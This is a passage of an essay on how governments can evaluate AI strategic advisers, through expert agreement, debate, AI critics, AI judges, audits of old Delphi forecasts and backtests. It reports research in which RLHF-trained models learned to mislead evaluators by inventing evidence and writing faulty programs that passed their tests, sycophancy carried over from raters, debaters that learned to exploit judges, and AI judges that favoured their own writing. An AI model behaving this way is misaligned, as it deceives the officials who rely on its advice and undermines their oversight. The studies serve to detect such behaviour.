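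A higher figure still wouldn't show that the model could pick successful companies, because the comparison was with opinions and not with profits. Call the correlation between the model's scores and the investors' scores *a*, and the correlation between the investors' scores and later success *b*. The correlation between the model's scores and success can then lie anywhere in the range

*ab* ± √[(1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)].

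If the model's judgments have a correlation of *a* = 0.52 with the investors', and the investors' have a correlation of *b* = 0.3 with success (an invented figure), then the correlation between the model's judgments and success could be anywhere from −0.66 to 0.97. The model could be an excellent judge of start-ups or a terrible one. Agreement with the investors guarantees a positive correlation with success only if *a*² + *b*² is greater than 1. In this example, *a* would have to be above 0.95.

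The extremes of that range are unlikely, but investors and models may well make the same errors, because investors read the business press and models are trained on it. If both overrate any plan that mentions a fashionable technology, their scores will agree more closely but predict success less well. Reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting another panel's answers, has a similar weakness.

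Scoring an adviser by its agreement with experts also penalizes it for being right when they are wrong. In 1996, an adviser that correctly expected livestock cloning within a year would have been about eighteen years away from the Japanese panel's median forecast. Agreement is therefore a reasonable test for a weak adviser, which should at least know what specialists know, but a poor way to choose between strong ones. For strong advisers, it makes more sense to read the cases where they and the experts disagree.

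Csaszar and colleagues also compared plans written by people and by AI. For ten real start-up applications, they gave GPT-3.5 the entrepreneur's description of the problem and had it write the rest of the plan. They corrected the grammar and spelling in the entrepreneurs' versions so that these errors wouldn't affect the ratings. The 250 evaluators, all with investment experience, rated the AI plans 0.14 standard deviations higher and were five percentage points more likely to recommend them for a start-up programme.

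The researchers offer some evidence that these ratings were meaningful, since the evaluators also preferred applications that the programme had accepted. But this shows only that one group of experts agreed with another. Nobody built the companies in the AI plans, and in the experiment by Si and colleagues, the AI research ideas were also rated higher than the human ones until someone carried them out.

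### When the adviser can persuade the reviewer

Advice is harder to review when the adviser knows more about the subject than the reviewer, and harder still if the adviser has learned what reviewers like. An AI adviser can learn this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a preference model based on people's ratings scores its answers during training.

Wen and colleagues tested whether this kind of training made answers better or only more convincing. They used questions about long stories and programming problems, both with known answers, and gave evaluators three minutes to judge a story answer and ten to judge a program. After the models were trained, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points for programs and by 6.0 or 9.4 points for story answers, depending on the scoring model, but the answers were barely more correct. In one version of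 the story task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained models had started to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

The study became a standard warning, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in it. The scoring model wasn't given the story, so it could reward only answers that sounded right. The model being trained was given such a short extract that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made a few other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the work with human evaluators. Even so, the original figures now look like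 a poor guide to ordinary training.

The faulty experiment's results may be a better guide to training on strategic advice, because nobody who rates a plan for 2046 knows how it will turn out. A model that learns from such ratings is in much the same position as the model in that experiment. A further run, which used the newer model but still lacked the missing text, is somewhat reassuring. Accuracy stayed near the level of guessing but did not fall as the model's reward rose.

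Chandna and colleagues accept the general danger and point out that it has already appeared in products trained on users' reactions. Some of it starts with the raters. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises earlier research on Anthropic's preference data, which found that evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which this kind of bias in ratings carries over into a model's behaviour. A ministry that picks reviewers who already favour gas could therefore end up with a model that is extremely good at arguing for gas.

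### Debate and AI critics

Other AI systems can help a reviewer who doesn't know enough to judge the advice alone. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model picks one. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 in the hope that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one model.

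*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large test, with 507 people across five experiments. The topics were scientific and technical developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life. Judges first chose between a true statement and a false one, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns each, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When judges read a single consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

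The debate group's accuracy of 57.6% is a real improvement from a low starting point, but guessing would get 50%. The percentages imply that the group had about 90 judges, too few to show that its result is better than guessing. The comparison with consultancy is also a little unfair to the consultants, because the researchers made them argue for the false statement half the time. A weighted vote among several human judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

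AI judges gained much less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Larger panels of AI judges were not significantly more accurate. When similar judges discussed a case, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. Organisers of Delphi panels face a similar difficulty with human experts. More diverse panels of AI judges showed the opposite pattern.

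An aid that needs fewer resources is a critic, a model that looks for faults in another model's answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critics on programming and logic problems, using five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. The stronger model defended its own answer, which makes the comparison fairer. In three pairings, adding a critic reduced the share of incorrect answers that the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points. It made no difference in the other two. Rounds of rebuttal after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

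Critics helped when they could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could, and when the judge checked their claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. It makes sense in programming, where a critic can supply an input that makes the program fail and even a weak judge can confirm the failure by running it.

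Much long-term advice depends on claims that no one can check when the advice is given. An official can check a critic's claim that a plan for new reactors counts the same power station twice, but the claim that batteries will become cheap enough by 2040 to make two of the reactors unnecessary is only another forecast. Two debaters built from the same model may also share an assumption, such as steady growth in demand, that neither challenges.

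The conditions for success are also hard to verify. Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic was better than a judge by comparing both with an answer key. A ministry could run that comparison on old engineering questions, but a critic that excels at them may be no better than the judge at predicting how a rival government will behave. Elasky and colleagues did not test whether their result holds for subjects where a computer can't check the answers.

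Developers have begun to use debate in training as well as in review. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues showed that debate training made models less likely to exploit flaws in their scoring than ordinary training on AI feedback did. In another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, debate training raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge, a problem researchers can at least detect in that field.

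For now, an AI critic is probably most useful on a strategy paper for listing claims that a person can check within a week. An official can then look up the closing dates, repeat the sums and read the cited reports. The official should expect some false alarms, because AI critics sometimes invent problems.

### AI models as judges

Expert time is expensive, so many developers and researchers now use language models to grade answers. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which strong AI judges matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. The judges also tended to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and answers they had written themselves. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports earlier findings that AI judges need checking against people for each kind of work, and that AI reviews of research papers focus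 on technical validity and give too little attention to novelty. An AI judge with the same habit might give high marks to a technically sound energy plan that misses the most important development.

A model's preference for its own work is awkward to measure, since its work may really be better. One solution is to have two models grade each other. Suppose advisers A and B each write 100 memos and both grade all 200, with the names removed. These scores are invented:

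| Judge | Average for A's memos | Average for B's memos | Lead given to its own memos |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.6 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 7.1 | 7.3 | 0.2 |

If A's memos really are better, the lead A gives its own memos goes up and the lead B gives its own goes down by the same amount. Adding the two leads cancels out the difference in quality and leaves 1.0, so the average self-preference is half a point per model. If both models are equally biased, A's memos are better by 0.3 points. A ministry that used only A as the judge would have put the difference at 0.8 points.

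This calculation assumes that the two models would otherwise grade memos by the same standard. They could also share a bias towards AI writing in general, which the calculation would miss because it cancels out. To detect it, the ministry would need people to grade a sample of memos from both human and AI authors. Removing the names isn't enough to prevent self-preference, because a model may favour a style it also writes in.

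Adding judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. If each judge's errors have the same variance and any two judges' errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging *k* judges leaves a fraction *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k* of a single judge's error variance. When *r* is 0.6, averaging seven judges leaves 66% of the variance, and averaging a thousand leaves 60%. Averaging two judges whose errors are uncorrelated leaves 50%. A ministry would therefore gain more from one additional reviewer with different training and sources than from a hundred more copies of the same model.

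The ministry can also test its reviewers, human or AI, by planting mistakes. An official could take twenty sound memos, put one false figure or broken inference in each, and count how many a reviewer catches. Including untouched memos would show how often the reviewer objects to good work. The mistakes should be ones a persuasive adviser might make, such as leaving out the cheapest alternative, because a reviewer who catches every wrong date may still miss that kind of mistake.

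## Checking old forecasts and recommendations decades later

A retrospective audit systematically checks old forecasts or recommendations against what later happened. Reviewers of an energy plan can catch a double-counted power station today, but they must wait until the 2040s to check whether demand grew as the plan assumed. Because of this wait, nearly all the evidence about such audits concerns advice that people gave in the last century.

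### How an audit works

In 1987 and 1992, Japan's national Delphi survey asked experts when a particular solar cell would come into practical use. The cell had to cover a large area, be made of amorphous silicon (a cheap, glass-like form), and turn more than 20% of the light into electricity. Yokoo reports that the experts predicted 1998 in the 1987 survey and 2004 in the 1992 survey.

An auditor should finalize the list of statements before looking up any outcomes, so that nobody can quietly drop the embarrassing ones. The auditor should then decide what any vague wording means, since "practical use" could mean one working power plant or a tenth of the market. Only then should the auditor gather evidence, such as manufacturers' data sheets and sales figures, and grade each statement.

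In 2009, a Japanese review panel graded the forecast of amorphous silicon solar cells with 20% efficiency as unrealised, and these cells still fall well short of that figure. But ordinary crystalline silicon solar panels now exceed 20% easily. A planner who relied on the forecast would have been wrong about the material but right about the efficiency, which is what mattered for the grid, so the auditor has to decide whether the material should affect the forecast's grade.

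The last step is to compare the forecasts' accuracy with that of a simple baseline, such as assuming that every trend continues or that nothing changes. A forecaster who predicts each year that August in Tokyo will be warmer than January is always right, but people learn nothing from the forecast.

### The audit of Japan's 1990s surveys

Japan has kept the questions and answers from every national survey since 1971, so its auditors start with a complete list. The Institute for Future Technology's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) describes an audit of 1,596 topics from the fifth (1992), sixth (1997) and seventh (2001) surveys. The seventh survey supplied 1,065 topics, 384 appeared only in the sixth, and the remaining 147 came from the fifth.

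The researchers sorted the topics by field, gave each an initial grade and searched for evidence such as press releases and news reports. Where they found no objective evidence, they sent an online questionnaire to a network of experts. People with experience of forecasting exercises then settled the final grades in meetings and interviews. Each topic ended in a standard phrase that stated the stage the technology had to reach: explanation, development, practical use or widespread use. This made grading easier because a laboratory prototype, for example, could not be counted as widespread use.

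About 70% of the topics had come true fully or in part. That figure includes the 147 topics from the fifth survey, which earlier auditors had already graded as failures. The rate for the other 1,449 topics would be about 77% if none of those 147 had come true since, and about 67% if all of them had.

When a topic had not come true, the graders attributed this to a technical problem, a social problem, cost, the arrival of an alternative technology, too little need, or something else. An earlier audit used similar categories, and Yokoo gives examples. Experts in 1992 expected an HIV vaccine by 2003, but technical problems prevented it. They expected a way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste by 2009, which ran into social problems, and deep-sea mining by 2006, which cost too much. They also expected a worldwide network of digital telephone lines by 2004, but an alternative technology took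 its place.

Technical problems were the most common reason for failure overall and explained more than 75% of the failures in medicine. Cost mattered more in energy and transport. A ministry could use that pattern when it reads new advice, for instance by asking what would happen to an energy plan if its main technology cost twice as much as expected.

Assigning a reason for a forecast's failure also takes judgment. In 1987 experts expected electronic newspapers, delivered by broadcast, to be in wide use by 2001. The auditors attributed the forecast's failure to low need. But millions of people now read newspapers on screens, so another grader could have given an alternative technology as the reason, or counted the forecast as partly realised.

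### How much the grading rule matters

The Institute for Future Technology's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* shows how panels graded each of the first five surveys about 20 years later. The first three percentage columns follow the order of the chart's legend, and the institute also states that few topics from the fifth survey had fully come true. The last two columns show the same grades under different scoring rules.

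| Survey | Graded in | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Full or partial | Half credit for partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 64% | 46.0% |
| Second | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 84% | 52.5% |
| Third | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 71% | 45.5% |
| Fourth | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 71% | 43.5% |
| Fifth | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 68% | 39.0% |

The first survey has the best record if only full realisation counts, and the worst if partial realisation also counts. In the fifth survey, partial realisation accounts for 58 of the 68 percentage points in the headline rate.

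The fall in full realisation from 28% to 10% doesn't prove that Japanese experts got worse at forecasting, because the questions also changed. Topics about widespread use rose from 19% of the first survey to 27% of the fifth, and graders often call these partly realised because their success depends on society as well as engineering. But even if all the extra topics were graded partly realised, they would explain only 8 points of the 22-point rise in partial realisation.

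The graders changed as well. A panel in 1994 decided that 84% of the second survey's topics had come true at least in part. *Shaping the Future* (Cuhls 2016) gives 68% for the same survey, apparently from a later check. Inventions rarely disappear, so the share should not have fallen unless the later graders were stricter or left out some topics. The 16-point gap is larger than the difference between most of the surveys.

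"Partly realised" is a very forgiving grade. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the fifth survey that supposedly arrived more than five years early, and the panels had graded all 13 as only partly realised. One was that scientists would clarify the neurobiological basis of human emotion, which the experts expected in 2017. Scientists had clarified some of it by 2009, as they already had before 1992. An auditor could avoid this problem by grading each topic as it stood when the survey came out and again as it stands now, and giving credit only for the change.

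### What a 70% rate means

Even if everyone agreed on the 70%, it wouldn't show that the survey respondents were good forecasters. Committees chose the topics, often because they looked promising, and the respondents then predicted dates. In the audit of the first five surveys, the graders didn't compare those dates with what happened, because the exact year a technology arrives can be hard to determine. The rate would therefore have been the same whatever dates the respondents gave.

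Grading the dates would be more informative. A median answer of 2009 means that half of the experts expected the technology by then, so if the panel was well calibrated, about half of the topics with that median should have arrived by 2009. By that year, 10% of the fifth survey's topics had fully arrived and 68% had arrived at least in part. If topics with dates around 2009 were typical, the experts were far too hopeful when only full arrival counts, and somewhat too cautious when partial arrival counts too.

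Topics with early forecast dates generally came true more often. Of the topics experts expected only after the 20-year check, 20–30% had already come true at least in part, well below the overall rate. The life sciences were an exception, with 29 of 46 such topics at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two had come true by then.

Some forecast dates got later with each survey. In 1977, experts expected that by 1993 there would be a way to stop cancer from spreading. In the 1982 survey, experts in two separate fields gave 1999 and 2003. By 1992 the dates were 2007 and 2011, and the ninth survey put the development of a drug in 2023 and its general use in 2032. On this question, a forecaster who looked only at how far the date had slipped would have done better than the cancer specialists.

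A success rate also leaves out topics the committees never thought to include. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched the archive of about 10,000 survey topics for "AI" and its Japanese equivalent. They found 14 topics in the 1992 survey, one in 2005, none in 2010 and 44 in 2025. A keyword search misses topics with different wording, and committees pick topics a few years before publication. Still, even if every topic in the 2010 survey came true, the survey would have failed to name one of the most important technologies of the next fifteen years.

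### Other audits and other rules

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, studied forecasts from the 1990s, mostly for 2020. The forecasts came from five sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Kott and Perconti extracted 81 statements about ground warfare and asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade them from 0 to 1. A statement counted as true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a proven prototype of the system, offered it for sale, or used it, even experimentally.

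The average grade was 0.76. Kott and Perconti also report that 81% of the statements scored at least half, and that 89% pointed towards research that still looked promising. The share of statements that scored more than half was 73%.

They probably raised the result by leaving out statements that were too vague to grade and by not counting technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict, though they call such misses just as serious as false predictions. Grading the statements about two years before the deadline probably lowered it. Where a forecaster wrote that a technology might arrive if research went well, they graded a flat claim that it would arrive, which the forecaster never made. This could have moved the result either way.

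The differences between fields are more reliable than the overall figure, because the same scientists graded every field by the same rule. Forecasts about sensors averaged 0.95, while those about weapons that fire at visible targets averaged 0.50. Across all fields, forecasts about gathering and using information averaged 0.87 and those about physical equipment averaged 0.65, a gap too large to attribute to chance. An adviser's good record on software is therefore only weak evidence that the same adviser's forecasts about reactors will be accurate.

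Kott and Perconti compare their result with earlier audits by Albright, by Parente and Anderson-Parente, and by Fye and colleagues.

| Audit | Forecasts | Years ahead | Rule | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | Military technology | 20–30 | Working system anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Albright | Technology, made in 1967 for 2000 | 33 | Judged correct or not | About 80% in computing and communications, under 50% elsewhere |
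| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 developments in mental health care | 30 | Happened or not | 72% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated technology forecasts | 11 or more | Right within 30% of the time ahead | 14% |

Much of the gap between 76% and 14% may come from the studies' different scoring rules. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that armies would have a certain drone by 2020. Fye and colleagues would allow an error of 7.5 years in either direction, from mid-2012 to mid-2027. If the drone appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as right and Fye and colleagues would count it as wrong. A government that only wants to know which technologies to prepare for might accept that error, but one that has to order equipment years in advance could not.

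The forecasters in the mental health study expected nine developments to happen and another nine not to, which gives the study a useful baseline. They were right about 13 of the 18, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 5% of the time. The result is encouraging, but it rests on very few forecasts.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at past forecasting exercises with horizons of ten years or more and concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from them. Many forecasts were too vague to judge, and the information needed to judge precise ones could be hard to find. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and most audits had no baseline. He also found that most arguments about whether long-range forecasting is feasible relied on anecdotes.

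Muehlhauser's criticism applies well to the headline rates, which depend so much on the rule, but less to comparisons within one audit, such as sensors against weapons. The headline rates are cited more widely, though. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), a summary for the NATO Defense College, puts the accuracy of such forecasts at "76% or better", depending on the definition.

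### Checking AI scenarios

AI is moving fast enough for people to check detailed scenarios about it within a few years. In August 2021, before ChatGPT came out, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", an imagined history of AI from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) divided the scenario for 2022 to 2024 into 35 predictions. By its yearly figures, 19 were entirely correct, nine were ambiguous or partly correct, and seven were wrong. The share of entirely correct predictions fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of 16 for 2024.

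That is impressive for a story about a field that changed so much, but the result again depends on whether partly correct predictions count: 54% were entirely correct, and 80% were at least partly correct. The evaluator graded them in about an hour, mostly by intuition. The predictions also depend on one another. If AI systems keep improving as developers make them larger, many of the predictions come true together, so 35 correct ones would be weaker evidence than 35 correct predictions on separate subjects.

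Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists exceptions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The surge of AI propaganda he expected did not appear. A grader who checked only whether the first two events had happened would mark both forecasts as correct, but both would be wrong under the rule that Fye and colleagues used.

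Kokotajlo later led the work on "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI agents surpass people and escape human control. When his organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, readers disagreed over what it had predicted. One reader noticed that the text seemed to place the release of certain AI systems at the end of a year, and a widely shared graph around the middle. A table of dates in the original would have settled the question.

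Predictions with numbers are easier to grade, though people still argue about them. *How did Leo do?*, an early 2026 check of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", reports that he predicted AI revenue at an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. The highest rate at the time of the check was $60 billion, which the evaluator called the clearest miss. A reader objected that being off by less than a factor of two wasn't bad, especially with months still to go, and the evaluator agreed that the rating was harsh. An auditor could avoid such arguments by deciding in advance how large an error to accept.

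A long-run model can have mostly accurate inputs and still give misleading results. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a check of work by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, who modelled when AI would reach very advanced abilities. They were close on how much developers would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy. But they expected better algorithms to make training 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and 200% a year by 243, a 65-fold difference that an auditor would miss by simply scoring the model two out of three.

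*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) uses a format that is easier to audit. In each of five areas, such as mathematics and video, it names one task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If those probabilities are right, AI should manage about five of the ten tasks. A much higher count would suggest that the forecaster underestimates AI, and a Brier score would measure how well the forecaster distinguished easy tasks from hard ones.

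### Hindsight, survival and self-grading

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once we know what happened, to overestimate how predictable it was. It also changes people's memories of their own forecasts. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various results of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow were. When they later asked the same people to recall their answers, many remembered giving higher odds than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

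Written records protect an audit from faulty memory, but a grader can still read an old forecast too generously. Kott and Perconti's list includes the statement that "a system will use automated target recognition". A grader who has seen videos of today's drones may picture one of them, while a reader in 1996 might have pictured something much more modest. One solution is for someone who doesn't know the outcomes to write the grading rules. A person who lived through the period could hardly do this, but a language model trained only on older text could.

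Selective survival is a separate problem, because people remember and reread the old forecasts that came true. Kott and Perconti remark on the "uncanny accuracy" of technologies in the novel they used, and that accuracy may be one reason people still discuss its predictions. Suppose 200 people each make ten predictions by tossing a coin. About two of them will get at least nine right. If those two become famous, anyone who audits only famous forecasters will mistake their luck for great skill.

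Japan's surveys largely avoid this problem within the country because the archive covers every topic, whether or not it came true. But their long history is unusual. According to Cuhls, most other countries let their forecasting programmes lapse in the 1970s after failing to foresee the oil shock. Kokotajlo's essay is harder to interpret. A fair assessment would compare it with what other well-informed people expected in 2021, including those whose predictions nobody rereads.

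Self-grading makes both problems worse. Kokotajlo reviewed his own 2021 essay in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). Even Japan's audits aren't fully independent. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, which has run the surveys since the fifth one, commissioned the audit of the 1990s topics from an institute that had long helped to run them. Authors can help explain what they meant, but they should do so before anyone looks up the outcome, and somebody else should do the grading.

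### Auditing a recommendation

Nearly all these audits grade forecasts. Recommendations are harder to grade because the auditor also has to estimate what would have happened if the government had done something else.

Cuhls reports that in 1972 Japanese ministries used the first Delphi survey to clearly signal to companies that they should bet on the fax machine. The fax machine became a great success, so the forecast deserves a good grade. The quality of the recommendation depends on whether companies would have developed the machine anyway and what else their engineers could have built.

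Cuhls argues that counting realised topics is the wrong way to evaluate foresight. If a government reads about a technology in a survey, decides against it and stops the funding, the topic never comes true even though the survey informed the decision. That is a fair objection to a simple success rate, but it doesn't excuse failures such as the HIV vaccine, which nobody decided against. The Japanese list of reasons has no category for technologies that governments abandoned on purpose. Auditors could add one and leave those topics out of the rate.

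For a recommendation to order four reactors, an auditor could start with the assumptions behind it, such as the price of gas and the growth of demand, and grade each one as a forecast. The auditor could then rerun the original comparison with the real figures. Suppose the reactors cost £40 billion and the auditor estimates that the same electricity from gas, wind and batteries would have cost between £35 billion and £55 billion. The range is wide because nobody knows how quickly batteries would have spread without the reactors. The reactors are cheaper across most of that range, but the auditor can't give a firm verdict.

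Even a firm verdict would be only about the outcome. To judge the advice itself, the auditor would have to repeat the comparison using the original documents and ignore how gas prices turned out.

### When the adviser is a retired model

By 2046 a ministry will have replaced its 2026 model many times. A verdict on the old model's advice can't help it choose a new one, so the usual form of audit works poorly for AI advice.

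Checking old forecasts works better for testing methods. Suppose one procedure has the model answer immediately, and another has it search for evidence, list objections and then give a probability. If the longer procedure does better with each of several successive models, the ministry has some reason to use it with the next. But a prompt that helps a weak model may make a strong one perform worse, so the ministry would need to keep testing the procedure.

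Muehlhauser notes that very few studies of past forecasts allow confident conclusions about what made them accurate. Ministries can solve this problem for future auditors by randomly assigning questions to procedures now. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a procedure that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 70% of the time, they would need about 350 independent questions for each. Human experts could hardly answer that many, but language models can, and the answers to many of the questions could be known within a few years.

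AI can also do much of the grading. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 1,499 forecasting questions and resolved them a few months later. Three AI agents searched the web for each answer, and a fourth, using a different model, handled the 131 questions on which they disagreed. An expert forecaster then checked 100 randomly chosen questions and found four errors. The team estimates that the accuracy is about 95%, with an error rate between 1.6% and 9.8%.

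Checking each question by hand took 13 minutes on average. At that speed, one person would need about 350 hours for the 1,596 Japanese topics and more than 2,000 hours for the whole archive. AI agents could grade every topic several times under different rules, so readers would see the strict rate, the generous rate and the accuracy of the dates together.

But the 95% figure may not hold for old surveys. Bosse and colleagues started with 14,073 questions, removed duplicates, and kept only those that AI checkers rated as exceptionally clear and easy to resolve. Very few of the Japanese topics would pass. The system also tended not to cancel questions that had no answer, and "impossible to tell" is often the right grade for statements from 1992. It cancelled only one of the three questions in the sample that it should have cancelled, and the first three agents alone would have cancelled none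 of the 1,499.

Errors in one direction distort the results more than random errors do. If a grader passes every topic that came true but also passes 20% of those that did not, it will report a rate of 68% when the true rate is 60%. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but an auditor should still have people grade a random sample and check which direction the model's errors go. If AI also wrote the advice, the auditor should remember that models tend to favour their own writing.

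### What to store now

Future auditors can only check what today's governments keep. For advice on new reactors, a useful record might look like this:

| What to store | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact question and all instructions | The full prompt, including any that the software supplier added |
| The system | Model version, date, settings and search tools |
| Everything the model read | Saved copies, since links stop working |
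| Every answer | All 20 runs, including those that the ministry disliked |
| Dated claims with probabilities | A 30% chance that national electricity demand doubles by 2046 |
| Rules for grading | "Demand" means annual consumption in the official statistics |
| A baseline | Demand keeps growing at its average rate for the past ten years |
| Options the adviser rejected | Gas, wind and batteries, with their expected costs |
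| What the government did | It ordered two reactors instead of four |

Ministries should write the grading rules when they receive the advice, before anyone knows the outcome. They should also register each request before they see the answer. Otherwise, officials could ask twenty times and store only the answer that supports their plan.

Some advice has to stay secret, but a ministry can still prove later that nobody has altered it. It can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, which is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from the contents. Changing even one word of the file would produce a different string. The ministry should also set review dates, perhaps two, five and ten years ahead, for the claims whose outcomes will be known early. A national audit office would be a better keeper of the archive than the ministry that took the advice.

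## Testing AI advisers on the past and in simulated worlds

Many outcomes of today's AI advice won't be known until the 2040s, however well the advice is archived. Testers can get results within days by giving the adviser problems from the past or from a simulated world. A backtest gives the adviser only the information people had at a past date, then compares its forecasts or advice with what happened next. A simulation puts the adviser in charge of an invented company or country, and a computer works out the results. Backtests use real outcomes, but the adviser may already know them. Simulations avoid that problem, but their outcomes depend on rules that somebody made up.

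### Replaying prediction markets

On a prediction market such as Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price is roughly the traders' estimate of its probability. In *HINDCAST*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) built a backtest from closed markets.

For each market, Ye and colleagues choose a past date and let a model search a frozen copy of Reddit, a discussion site, with 18.3 million posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. The database checks the time stamp of every item and withholds anything from after the chosen date, however the model words its search. The model then gives a probability, which the researchers score against the outcome. They can also compare it with the market price on the same date, which is a human forecast from the same period. Each model answers without searching as well, so the gap between its two scores shows how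 much the evidence helped.

Nine open models, none larger than 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), forecast the outcomes of 216 markets with nearly equal numbers of yes and no outcomes. Search improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine. Qwen3-32B had the best result, improving from 0.234 to 0.179. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. Five models did worse than that without search, and three still did worse with search.

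Search helped most with sports and awards, where Reddit users discuss checkable facts in detail. It hurt forecasts most in entertainment, where nearly all the markets were about whether a particular song would be number one on the Billboard chart that week. Most songs never reach number one, and without search the models usually stayed close to that base rate. With search, they found posts from excited fans and treated the excitement as evidence. An AI adviser could make the same mistake when it reads about fusion power or quantum computing, which also attract a lot of excitement.

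The choice of markets probably makes search look more helpful than it is. Ye and colleagues had an AI judge that knew how each market had ended look through the archive for evidence on both sides, and they kept only the markets where it rated the evidence as strong. A real forecaster can't skip the questions where the evidence is thin or misleading. The forecasts were also very short-range, with a median of 23 days between the chosen date and the market's close.

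### How the answer leaks in

If someone asks a current model who will win the 2022 World Cup, it will name Argentina with near certainty because its training data includes the result. Suppose a fair forecast before the tournament was 15%. A forecaster who gave that figure would get a Brier score of 0.72, where lower is better. A model that answers 99% would get 0.0001, but nobody could have acted on its forecast before the tournament because it depends on the result.

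Remembering even a small share of the answers can make a model look like a better forecaster than it is. Suppose forecasts are scored so that 0 is perfect and higher scores are worse. If a model remembers the answers to a fifth of the questions and averages 0.20 on the rest, its overall score is 0.16. It will rank above a better forecaster that remembers nothing and averages 0.18. Newer models have also read about more recent events, so their scores on the same backtest questions can keep improving even if their forecasting has not.

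The frozen archive prevents a model from finding outcomes through search, but the model may have already learned them in training. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by using models released before the test period. Testing this year's best model therefore means waiting for new markets to close, though a few weeks may be enough.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe leaks that are harder to notice. In one, a model can deduce the answer from the fact that it is already known. For example, someone in 2021 could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If a tester puts that question to a model in 2025 and already has the answer, it must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. The model can work this out without knowing anything about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the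 questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, needed no forecasting for this kind of reason.

This leak is worst for long-range questions. A 2026 backtest can include a 2020 question about whether something will happen by 2040 only if events have already settled it. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions whose answers could be confirmed by now, whatever the outcome. Questions with a twenty-year horizon would therefore have to date from 2006 or earlier, and every current commercial model was trained on text about the years since then.

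Questions that an AI system writes from old news reports have another weakness. Journalists mostly report things that happened, so a question can reveal its own answer. On one such dataset, even weak classifiers using shortcuts in the questions got over 80% right. One question, which nobody would have thought to ask in October 2024, was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November.

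Ordinary search engines also leak later information. Paleka and colleagues limited a search to January–September 2024 and still got a page about Nihon Hidankyo's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced that October. In another case, a search for "wuhan" with a cutoff of December 2018 put the city's Institute of Virology near the top. The articles may have been old, but their ranking probably reflected what people wanted to know after the pandemic began.

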